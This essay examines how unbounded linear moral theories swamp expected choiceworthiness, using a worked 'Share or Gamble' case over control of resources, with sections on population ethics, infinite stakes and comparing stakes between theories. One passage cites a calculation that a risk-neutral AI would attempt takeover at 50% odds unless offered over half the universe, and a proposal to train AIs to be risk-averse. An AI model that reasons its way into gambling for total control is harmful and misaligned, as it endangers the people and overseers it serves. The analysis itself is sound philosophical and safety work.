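# How unbounded linear moral theories swamp expected choiceworthiness, and what the remedies imply for gambles over control

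## Moral uncertainty and gambles for control of resources

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the nets would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is permissible. Government ministers may likewise agree on every effect of a carbon tax and still not know how to weigh the people who will benefit from it in future against the people who would pay for it now.

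Of the several rules philosophers have proposed for choosing under moral uncertainty, the most prominent is to average how good each option would be according to each moral theory, giving more weight to the theories that the chooser finds more probable. On some theories, the value of resources grows in proportion to their quantity, without limit, so a decision about who controls most of the world's resources can matter enormously more on those theories than on their rivals. A theory of this kind may then determine the choice even for someone who thinks it very probably false, a problem philosophers call swamping. It may also determine how much risk that person takes, because it can favour staking a modest, secure holding on a chance of getting everything.

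### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The principal is the person or body that has to choose. The principal's credence in each moral theory is the probability they give to that theory being true. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing that option if the theory is true. Options also have choiceworthiness under non-consequentialist theories. For example, under a theory of strict duties, a lie can have very low choiceworthiness even when it does no harm.

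Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, tells the principal to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average. For an option A and theories 1 to n, with credences p and choiceworthiness CW, the quantity to maximize is

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, works through a small case. Someone can avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. She has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology, which forbids the lie, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, which mildly favours it. Baker picks these numbers for illustration:

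| | Kantian deontology (1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Telling the truth scores (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and lying scores (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. MEC therefore recommends telling the truth, even though she thinks there is a 2/3 probability that she ought to lie. This is because lying is much worse than telling the truth if Kant is right, but only slightly better if the utilitarians are right.

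The sum makes sense only if both columns use the same unit. Multiplying the utilitarian column by 100 changes the totals to 70 for the truth and 100 for the lie. This reverses the recommendation, even though each theory still ranks the two options as before. MEC therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, a statement of how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another.

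MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging across moral theories by arguing that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment as uncertainty about facts, for which expected utility theory is the standard account. People are unsure about both biological and non-biological propositions, and about some that can be known only by observation and others by reasoning alone. Nobody thinks that each sort needs its own decision theory, so an exception for moral propositions looks arbitrary. Expected utility reasoning can apply even to necessary truths, such as the digits of π. A person who has not worked out the thousandth digit can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. This example is a reply to the objection that moral truths are necessary, so there is no real "chance" of utilitarianism being true in the way there is a chance of rain.

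Their other example is more persuasive. Sophie is certain that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two doubts called for different decision rules, she might have reason to devote considerable resources to finding out which one she had before choosing her dinner. MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre. But Baker points out that if we treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, we also inherit whatever is wrong with maximizing expected value under factual uncertainty, including that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can outweigh a near-certain good.

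Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among them. Most participants in the debate, however, want a rule that someone in doubt can follow. My Favourite Theory, the simplest rival to MEC, is one such rule. Under it, the principal acts on whichever theory she finds most probable and ignores the rest. Its main attraction is that it needs no common unit. In Baker's case, it implies that one should lie.

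My Favourite Theory has two serious weaknesses. It disregards stakes, so a principal with 49% credence that some species of animal matters morally would inflict massive harm on those animals for a very slight benefit to a human. It also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. My Favourite Theory implies that she should kill. If she then notices that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, at 30% each, the rule implies that she should not, even though both versions recommend killing and her total credence in utilitarianism is still 60%. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, answered that two versions count as one theory only if they can never differ on what to do. This settles how to count theories, but it divides them so finely that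 a principal's favourite may hold only a percent or two of her credence. Gustafsson withdrew his support in 2022, arguing that the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory the principal takes seriously.

### Linear and bounded theories

On a linear moral theory, each additional unit of resources adds the same value, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which measures the goodness of a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it, is the usual example. More resources can support more happy lives, and each life counts in full however many there already are. The view has intuitive appeal, since it is hard to see why saving a third person should count for less because two others are already safe.

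*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, estimates that humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear theory, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A bounded theory sets a ceiling on value. The bounded theories that matter here have a ceiling low enough to reach with a small share of resources. For example, a theory might hold that a free, happy and peaceful civilization around one star is already about as good as things can get. If the ceiling instead applies to the value of the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast, then everything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Over so small a change, even a curve that is flattening out is almost a straight line, so the theory is linear in practice. A low ceiling requires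 a limit on the value of the difference that humanity makes, and Forethought thinks that theories of this sort face major problems. They are still close to what many people believe, at least before they start reading population ethics.

Linear and bounded theories differ most sharply in how they rank gambles. Suppose that controlling all resources has value V on a linear theory. A guaranteed share s of all resources is then worth s × V, and so is a gamble with probability s of controlling everything and otherwise nothing. The theory therefore ranks a guaranteed tenth of all resources equally with a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything, and any improvement in the odds makes the gamble better. Now suppose that a bounded theory has a maximum value C, which a tenth of all resources is enough to reach. The guaranteed tenth is worth C, but the one-in-ten chance of everything is worth only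 C/10, because the other nine tenths add no value when the gamble succeeds.

This derivation assumes that a theory ranks gambles by their expected value. Forethought builds the assumption into its definition of value, on which one future is more than twice as good as another if and only if a 50/50 gamble between the better future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the worse one. Value in that sense is linear only if the indifference holds. Baker treats value and risk separately. Someone who maximizes expected dollars must turn down a sure $49 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, whereas someone averse to risk may take the $49 without denying that each dollar is worth as much as the last. A moral theory could also hold that value is linear and still recommend caution. The linear theories that cause trouble for MEC combine linear value with risk neutrality.

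Forethought notes that a linear theory ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed wonderful civilization confined to the solar system. The same reasoning applies to any agent with linear aims. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates that a risk-neutral AI system that thought a takeover had a 50% chance of success would give up the attempt only for more than half the universe. Partly for this reason, the paper proposes training AI systems to prefer $40 for sure to a 50% chance of $100.

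Value could even grow faster than resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To that agent, a 50% chance of getting all matter, M, would be worth M²/2, while getting half of it for certain would be worth only M²/4. Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare, but linear theories raise the problem even without them.

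### Share or Gamble

A single case with fixed numbers makes it possible to compare the rules that philosophers have proposed. A principal divides its credence between a linear theory, L, and a bounded theory, B. It has two options:

- Share: control 10% of all resources for certain.
- Gamble: take a 20% chance of controlling 100%, and otherwise control nothing.

Let x be the fraction of all resources that the principal ends up controlling. The theories value it as follows:

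L(x) = K × x

B(x) = 20 × x as long as x is at most 0.05, and 1 for anything above that

B reaches its ceiling of 1 at 5% of resources, so Share provides twice what B needs. K is the stakes ratio: the value of controlling everything on L, divided by the ceiling of B. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

| | Value on L | Value on B |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.1K | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.2K | 0.2 |

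L favours Gamble by two to one, and B favours Share by five to one. A theory "favours" an option only in the sense that the option is more choiceworthy if the theory is true.

K does not affect how L ranks the options. For a safe share s and a chance q of everything, L ranks Gamble above Share whenever Kq > Ks, or equivalently q > s. With a safe share of 10%, L ranks Gamble higher at any chance above 10%, whether K is 2 or 2 trillion. K matters only when a rule puts L and B on one scale, and L's preferences do not determine what K should be.

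On B, no gamble beats a safe share of 10%, because Share already guarantees the maximum value of 1. Even a 99% chance of everything is worth only 0.99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this extreme caution near the ceiling among the counterintuitive results of bounding value in ethics. B is less cautious when the safe share is smaller. If the share were only 1%, it would be worth 0.2 on B, exactly as much as Gamble, and if it were any smaller, Gamble would be better on B too.

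Under My Favourite Theory, a principal takes Share if it finds B more probable than L, and Gamble if it finds L more probable.

### Lotteries over control and lotteries over use

Gamble is a lottery over control, in which chance determines how much the principal ends up with. A principal in moral doubt might also let chance determine how it uses resources it already holds. It could keep its 10% and toss a coin, using all of it as L recommends if the coin lands heads and as B recommends if it lands tails. This lottery decides which theory guides the use of the resources, while the amount the principal controls stays the same.

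The choice between Share and Gamble assumes that the principal can put whatever it controls to some purpose that is good on both theories. Such purposes may exist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree on a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Where the best uses conflict, the principal has to divide its resources between them or pick one by lottery. Suppose that, on each theory, resources have value only when put to that theory's preferred use. An even split of the 10% puts 5% to each use, which is worth 0.05K on L and 1 on B. A coin toss for the whole 10% is also worth 0.05K on L, but only 0.5 on B. The split and the lottery are again equally good on the linear theory, and the lottery is again worse on the bounded theory.

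The same lottery can be a gamble over control or only over which values the resources serve, depending on whose position one takes. Tomasik describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, in a race for total power with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning, and a win is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so each side expects 50. A compromise that spares the species the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to each side for certain. For the animal welfarists, the race is a gamble over control, since they end up with everything or nothing. But if a principal with some credence in both sets of values were certain to keep the resources, and tossed a coin between the same two outcomes, it would be gambling only on which values its resources serve.

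## Testing whether one theory decides the outcome

Under MEC, a theory that the principal considers very improbable can settle a choice if it has enough at stake. For Share and Gamble, we can calculate exactly how much is enough. With credence p in L and 1 − p in B, the two options have these totals:

EC(Share) = p × 0.1K + (1 − p) × 1

EC(Gamble) = p × 0.2K + (1 − p) × 0.2

Moving from Share to Gamble gains 0.1K on L and loses 0.8 on B. MEC therefore picks Gamble when 0.1pK is greater than 0.8(1 − p), which rearranges to

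K > 8(1 − p)/p

If the principal finds the theories equally probable, K only has to exceed 8. At 1% credence in L it has to exceed 792, and at 0.1% it has to exceed 7,992. The same test works for any two theories that rank two options in opposite orders. Each theory gives a figure for how much better its higher-ranked option is. The improbable theory decides the choice if its figure divided by the other theory's is greater than the odds against the improbable theory.

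A theory with high stakes should have some extra influence, so passing this test once does not prove that something is wrong. It helps to hold K fixed and vary the credence. If K is 20, MEC switches from Share to Gamble when credence in L passes about 29%, so the principal's credences matter a good deal. If K is 10,000, the switch comes at about 0.08%, and a principal could go from 99% confidence in L to 99.9% confidence in B without changing MEC's recommendation.

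### The acceptance threshold

Gamble offers a 20% chance of total control, but the principal might accept worse odds. Replace the 20% with a chance q. The gamble is then worth qK on L and q on B, and the principal is indifferent between it and Share at

q* = (0.1pK + 1 − p)/(pK + 1 − p)

This is the acceptance threshold, the lowest chance of total control for which the principal gives up its safe 10%. For a principal with 1% credence in L, it depends on K as follows:

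| Stakes ratio K | Acceptance threshold q* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 54.8% |
| 792 | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.01% |

Someone certain of L would have a threshold of 10%. When K is 10,000, the principal's threshold is almost the same, even though it is 99% sure of B. It will trade a guaranteed tenth of all resources for an 11% chance of everything and an 89% chance of nothing. Under B, that trade gives up the best possible result, worth 1, for a prospect worth 0.11.

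The formula can also be written as q* = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)/(pK + 1 − p). The 0.1 is L's own threshold, and the second term reflects B's caution and shrinks towards zero as K grows. A swamped principal therefore becomes risk-neutral, like L. This happens because MEC averages the values that L assigns to whole gambles, and those values already include L's indifference between a sure tenth and a one-in-ten chance of everything. If L combined linear value with risk aversion, a swamped principal would become risk-averse in the same way.

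L alone can also determine the principal's goals. Suppose again that resources have value on each theory only when put to that theory's preferred use. An extra unit of resources adds pK to expected choiceworthiness if put to L's use. If put to B's use, it adds 20(1 − p) until value on B reaches its ceiling, and nothing after that. At 1% credence in L, a principal following MEC therefore devotes everything to L's use once K exceeds 1,980. If K is 10,000, the principal would put nothing to B's use, whether it held 10% of all resources or 100%. The gamble then makes no difference to value on B, so the acceptance threshold falls to exactly 10%.

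### Why any credence above zero can be enough

For any credence p above zero, 8(1 − p)/p is finite, so some value of K exceeds it. If K could never be greater than 10,000, L could not decide the outcome for a principal with less than 0.08% credence in it. But K has no such limit under a linear theory, because the value of controlling everything grows with the amount there is to control, while B's ceiling stays fixed. A principal who had considered only one galaxy, and then learned that 20 billion were within reach, would have to multiply K by 20 billion without gaining any evidence for L.

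This is the structure of fanaticism, which Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defines as the view that for every finite good and every probability above zero, some larger finite good is better to have with that probability than the smaller one is to have for sure. There are serious arguments for accepting fanaticism, but it is uncomfortable in practice. One example is Forethought's choice between a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, and a guaranteed civilization confined to the solar system. If the guaranteed civilization reaches B's ceiling but is worth almost nothing on L, and a near-best future amounts to using all resources well, then at 1% credence in L, MEC ranks the gamble higher when K exceeds about 9.9 million.

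That is a low bar for a linear theory. Forethought puts the number of stars that humanity could affect at about 10²². If L and B agreed on the value of a flourishing civilization around the first star, K would also be about 10²², and a credence in L of one in a hundred million billion would be enough for MEC to prefer the gamble. (Forethought offers the example as a point about value, not as advice to take the gamble.)

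### Ross's objection and its predecessors

Philosophers noticed the conflict between probability and stakes well before they named it. Gracely (1996), in *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories*, describes an agent who must decide whether to take an action that their most plausible ethical system mildly supports but a less plausible one strongly condemns. Gracely argues that the two judgments cannot be compared, so the agent should follow the most defensible theory. On that view, K has no meaning and swamping cannot arise.

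The current form of the objection to MEC goes back to Ross (2006), in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*. If theories can be compared, a theory on which every choice is enormously important can determine what an agent should do even when the agent has hardly any credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues credit Ross with raising the problem first and discuss two of his replies. One was to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive. The other was to say that the agent's credences are unreasonable, because a reasonable person would have zero or infinitesimal credence in such an extreme theory.

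MacAskill and colleagues reject the second reply. A person with zero credence in a theory is certain that no evidence could count in its favour, yet such evidence is easy to imagine. All of one's intellectual peers might come to believe the theory after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. Infinitesimal credences depart from standard Bayesianism, which represents credences as real numbers. They also seem overconfident in rejecting views that serious philosophers have held.

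Ross's advice has more force against amplified theories, which take an ordinary theory and multiply all its stakes by, say, a million. But total utilitarianism reaches huge stakes without that multiplication, just by counting every additional life in full. That idea is hard to dismiss as a fringe view, and it is enough to make a theory unbounded.

Letting an improbable theory decide the outcome is also not always a mistake. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence that all options are equally good, and splits the remaining 0.1% evenly between two theories that disagree. MEC will rank the options as if those two theories each had a credence of one half. This seems harmless, since the choice doesn't matter if all options are equally good. But B does not rank the options equally, so when L swamps B, the principal gives up something that is very valuable according to B.

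### Population ethics

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that swamping arises between theories that philosophers actually defend, at reasonable credences. A population axiology ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people may exist. The Total View ranks them by total wellbeing, as total utilitarianism does, and the Average View ranks them by average wellbeing. Impossibility theorems show that every axiology has some implication most people find hard to accept, so Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer has to be uncertain about which axiology is correct.

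Greaves and Ord then apply the expected value formula to the goodness of outcomes and call the resulting ranking the agent's "effective axiology". Besides the Total and Average Views, they consider two variable value views, on which each additional person adds less value than the one before, and two person-affecting views. Of the person-affecting views, presentism counts only past and present people, while necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses. They consider only theories that assign numerical values to outcomes, which excludes theories that leave some outcomes incomparable or rank them in a circle.

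Their first scenario adds one person, whose life is worth living but below average. If 999,999 people have a wellbeing of 50 and the new person has a wellbeing of 10, the addition is an improvement of 10 on the Total View and a loss of 40 divided by a million, or 0.00004, on the Average View. As the existing population grows, this loss shrinks towards zero, while the gain on the Total View stays at 10. The variable value views also tend towards indifference, and both person-affecting views are indifferent at any population size. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, and any fixed exchange rate between the theories, the effective axiology favours adding the person once the population is large enough.

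The result is awkward for defenders of variable value views, who wanted a theory that agrees with the Total View about small populations and with the Average View about large ones. An agent who is uncertain between the Total and Average Views does roughly the opposite.

In the other two scenarios, the Total View prevails because its own stakes grow without limit as the possible future population increases. One choice is whether to make present people slightly better off if doing so raises the risk of extinction. The other is whether present people should make sacrifices so that humanity can settle other planets. On some of the rival theories, the option that benefits present people is better, but never by more than a fixed amount.

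Greaves and Ord also ask whether real populations are large enough for this to matter. They assume that the Total View and a person-affecting view give the same value to any change in an existing person's wellbeing, and differ only about whether future people count. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people per century, or 70 trillion future lives. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 is then worth 700 million lives in expectation. If the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to achieve this, the loss is equivalent to seven million lives. The benefit is 100 times the loss, so the safer option's net gain on the Total View is 99 times its net loss on the person-affecting view. The Total View therefore decides the choice if the agent's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting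 view.

Space settlement gives a much larger ratio. Greaves and Ord imagine settling 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, in return for a 10% lower quality of life on Earth for a century. The Total View then favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. These ratios depend on assuming that the theories agree about existing people. Greaves and Ord find that the Total View can still prevail on some of the scales designed to give each theory an equal say, but only in more complicated circumstances.

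#### The effective Repugnant Conclusion

The Total View implies that for any population of very well-off people, however large, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living, provided it contains enough people. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Ord use the name "Effective Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that an agent who merely gives the Total View some credence must rank outcomes in the same way, and they show that this claim doesn't quite follow.

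Critical level views hold that adding a person improves an outcome only if that person's wellbeing is above some level α. The Total View is the special case in which α is zero. An agent with credence in several of these views will act as though all of that credence were in one view with an averaged critical level. For example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. As populations grow, this averaged view prevails. The agent is therefore committed only to the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives in the enormous population are barely above the averaged critical level.

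How reassuring this is depends on the agent's credences. If almost all of their credence within the family is in the Total View, the averaged level is close to zero, and the weak conclusion is nearly as repugnant as the original. The weak conclusion doesn't depend on how many people there could really be, unlike the ratios of 99 and 100 million, because the Repugnant Conclusion concerns arbitrarily large imaginary populations.

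#### Is the result a reason to reject MEC?

A minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good clearly shouldn't determine what one does. Greaves and Ord compare that case to Pascal's Mugging, Nick Bostrom's story about an unarmed mugger who promises any finite reward, however large, in return for a wallet. But people sensibly insure their homes even when the chance of ever making a claim is under 1%, and Greaves and Ord think their three scenarios are closer to insurance. An honest inquirer's credence in the Total and critical level views should probably be at least 1%, and in the scenarios these views override only mild opposing preferences. The weak Repugnant Conclusion is more like the mugging, since it follows at any credence above zero. It may therefore be a reason to modify expected value reasoning, but only for extreme combinations of tiny probabilities and vast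 stakes.

The principal with 1% credence in L falls between the two. Its credence is well within the range in which people buy insurance. But L overrides more than a mild preference, since with K at 10,000 the principal accepts an 89% chance of losing everything that B considers valuable. A modification that affected only minuscule credences would not change that choice. Greaves and Ord concede that some readers will take even the ordinary cases as a reason to reject the expected value approach, and they do not argue against that reaction.

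### High-stakes theories that disagree

So far, only one theory has had high stakes. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", on which every outcome has exactly the negative of its Total View value. Nobody believes this view, but the Total View would not swamp it. Some more plausible theories also count against large populations. If a theory has a high critical level and the additional lives would be mediocre, each new person makes things worse on that theory, and it can swamp every theory that favours a large population. Forethought notes that settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe from some environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives.

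Suppose the running case also includes such a theory, R, on which each unit of resources the principal controls makes the world worse by as much as it makes the world better on L. Credence in L stays at 1% and K at 10,000, and the credence for R comes out of B's 99%. R favours Share, which gives the principal less control in expectation. If credence in R is below about 0.92%, MEC still picks Gamble, because enough of L's advantage remains. If it is above 1%, R outweighs L, and MEC would pick Share even without B. B affects the choice only in the narrow range between these figures, although the principal's credence in B is still about 98%.

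Adding a second high-stakes theory therefore does little to restore B's influence. The choice now depends mainly on whether the principal has slightly more credence in L or in R, though it considers both very improbable. Changing either credence by a tenth of a percentage point can reverse the recommendation, and judgments about such small probabilities are rarely that precise.

### Infinite stakes

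Linear theories can have infinite stakes. Baker points out that a theory that adds up wellbeing implies that a world with infinitely many happy people is infinitely good, at least if the sum does not converge. Some non-consequentialist theories may have infinite stakes too. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible, and the natural way to represent such a prohibition is to give lying a value of minus infinity. One percent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so under MEC Doug should not lie, and the same holds for any credence in absolutism above zero.

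Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten people, so telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity as well. For any option in any decision, there is some theory on which it is infinitely right and another on which it is infinitely wrong, and a reasonable person's credence in each is above zero. Adding plus infinity to minus infinity gives no defined result, so MEC cannot rank any option above any other. This problem is known as infinitarian paralysis. MacAskill and colleagues say that it "simply breaks MEC". They therefore also reject Ross's suggestion of just accepting the fanatical conclusion, since MEC gives no conclusion to accept when every option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

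One possible repair is to subtract each option's probability of an infinitely bad result from its probability of an infinitely good one, then choose the option with the highest difference. This ends the paralysis, but Baker shows that the rule can recommend terrible options. Suppose one option guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of the greatest good. Another makes an enormous amount of extreme suffering almost certain, with a tiny chance of infinite value and an even tinier chance of infinite disvalue. The rule recommends the second option because it ignores finite outcomes whenever infinite ones are possible.

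Chen and Rubio (2020) proposed another repair using surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that behave more like ordinary numbers. If ω is such a quantity, then half of ω is less than ω, and ω minus ω is zero, so expected choiceworthiness is defined again. But a millionth of ω is still greater than every finite number. As Baker observes, a theory with infinite stakes, however improbable, will therefore swamp every theory with finite stakes.

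MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite value is an unsolved problem for decisions under factual uncertainty too, and that the best solution there will probably also work for moral uncertainty. One of their two replies specific to absolutist theories is that such a theory might only rank options, without measuring how much worse a lie is than a death, so MEC would have no infinite number to average. This reply does not help with total utilitarianism, which does measure how much better one population is than another.

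Their other reply is that Doug could assume that absolutism and utilitarianism attach the same disvalue to a lie, rather than the same value to saving a life. Saving a life is then infinitesimal in value on absolutism, and infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less intuitive than the first, but they don't think Doug can rule it out. In their example, he needs only about a hundredth as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism for MEC to recommend the lie.

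## Choosing how to compare stakes between theories

How far L swamps B depends on K, and neither theory gives a value for K. A principal who wants to use MEC therefore needs some other reason to choose one value over another. Philosophers disagree about whether there could be such a reason.

### The case against comparison

The most general sceptical argument starts from how value is measured within a single theory. On the usual account, the step from Z up to Y is as large as the step from Y up to X if Y for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of X or Z. A theory's rankings of gambles determine the relative sizes of all such steps, but not a unit, because doubling every number leaves the rankings unchanged. If there is nothing more to a theory than its rankings, it makes no sense to call a unit on L larger or smaller than a unit on B. MacAskill and colleagues attribute this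 argument to Ittay Nissan-Rozen and reject it.

James Hudson made a related point in 1989, in a passage that Tarsney quotes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*. Hudson imagines an agent with 60% credence that only pleasure is good and 40% credence that only self-realization is. One act would produce 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realization, and another would produce 9 and 30. To hedge, she would have to know whether the 28 extra units of self-realization outweigh the one unit of pleasure lost. Hudson thinks she can't know this, because she is certain that one of the two is worthless and therefore that they have no common measure.

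Brian Hedden treats swamping as evidence against comparing stakes between theories. Suppose a unit of total wellbeing counts the same as a unit of average wellbeing, and we could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. The gain on the Total View is then 12 billion times the loss on the Average View, so MEC recommends the increase unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% confident in the Average View. Hedden finds this crazy and argues that changing the exchange rate wouldn't help, because at any rate the Average View will swamp the Total View for small enough increases in population, and the Total View will swamp the Average View for large enough ones.

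MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would argue like this about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that hypothesis would have swamped any estimate of the test's expected utility. This was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. They think people who worry about swamping are bothered by the general problem of tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, which is a problem for decision theory and not for comparisons between theories.

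They also point out that people compare moral views all the time. We understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. A sceptic could say that this only reports where each person ranks it among wrongs. But someone who thinks that eating chicken is probably fine, and possibly a grave wrong, seems to have a reason to avoid it, and the strength of that reason depends on how grave the wrong would be, not on its rank. If such reasoning is ever sound, then some comparisons hold, and the argument about arbitrary units rules out too much. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that comparisons are never possible, but it does not show that L and B can be compared.

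If stakes can't be compared between the theories, MEC gives little guidance on lotteries over control. When the chance of winning everything is below 10%, both theories rank the safe share higher, so MEC can recommend it without a value for K. When the chance is between 10% and 100%, the theories disagree, and MEC has no common scale on which to add their values.

The principal then needs a different rule. MacAskill and colleagues would rescale each theory by the spread of its values, measured by variance. Tarsney suggests sorting theories into "comparability classes", whose members share enough content to be compared. The principal would average within each class and use some other rule between classes, such as acting on the most probable class. This avoids some of the trouble that My Favourite Theory has with counting theories, because the classes are much coarser than individual theories.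 But Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because it can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory, and his *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that other rules that avoid comparisons, including rescaling by variance, share this flaw.

### Comparing theories through what they share

Tarsney does not offer a general theory of comparison. He argues that some theories share enough content to be compared, and that this is enough to defend hedging between them. His main example is Clara, who is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good as well. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that values both. If we define a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on the second theory, the expected value of an option O is

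EV(O) = pleasure(O) + (1 − p) × beauty(O)

Suppose p is 0.6. An option with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty is worth 10, and one with 8 units of pleasure and 6 of beauty is worth 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.4. Clara should choose the second, even though she thinks it is probably worse. She can compare the theories in a common unit because she has no doubts about the value of pleasure, which both theories treat in the same way.

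A third theory can also connect two theories that have no values in common. If Clara has some credence in a view on which pleasure and knowledge are both good, she can use that view's exchange rate between them to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge. Hudson's agent can't do this, because her credences in the two single-value theories add up to 100%, leaving none for a third. Real people are rarely so sure that at most one thing is good.

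Hedging on shared principles doesn't always require a scale of value. In an example from Tarsney, David believes that an absolute prohibition binds him whenever he is more than 50% confident that it applies. He must decide whether to kill Thomas to save ten people, but he doesn't know whether Thomas is an innocent threat or a malicious one, or whether killing innocent threats is ever permissible. If he is 70% confident that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% confident that innocent threats may not be killed, his credence that the killing is forbidden is 42%. This is below his threshold, so he may kill Thomas. The procedure doesn't take into account how much is at stake, so no theory can swamp another.

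Sometimes the content two theories share only narrows the comparison between them to a range. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. The second theory might count the badly off for more than utilitarianism does, or the well off for less. If nothing in the theory settles which, Tarsney thinks the value it assigns to helping the badly off should be between one and two times the value utilitarianism assigns. This range settles many of Simone's choices, but not all.

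The comparison depends on exactly what the theories share. An earlier proposal by Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli looked for options whose values stand in the same ratios on both theories, then treated those values as equal. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives contradictory results. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16 and would each live nine more years if saved. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, saving Annie is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. But if both women are 64, saving Annie is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

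MacAskill and colleagues raise a different objection to Tarsney's version, which compares kinds of value instead of ratios. Suppose an agent considers three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each kind of value is worth the same on every theory that includes it, the first two theories together imply that beauty and pleasure are worth the same, which contradicts the third. Tarsney replies that the agent is irrational unless she has some belief that explains why a value counts for more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues say that this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that the agent needs any such belief. Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be few and small.

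### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues propose that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness, independent of any particular theory, on which different theories place the same options at different points. They compare choiceworthiness to physical quantities such as mass. They think we can ask whether one moral theory treats a lie as more wrong than another does, just as we can ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another does.

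MacAskill and colleagues' main argument is a story about Sophie, who at first thinks that everyone's welfare matters but that her family's and friends' welfare matters more because of her relationships with them. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could reach this view by deciding that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she could decide that she stands in a morally important relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more than she had thought. The two resulting theories rank all options the same way, but more is at stake on the second, which the paper calls an *amplified* version of the first.

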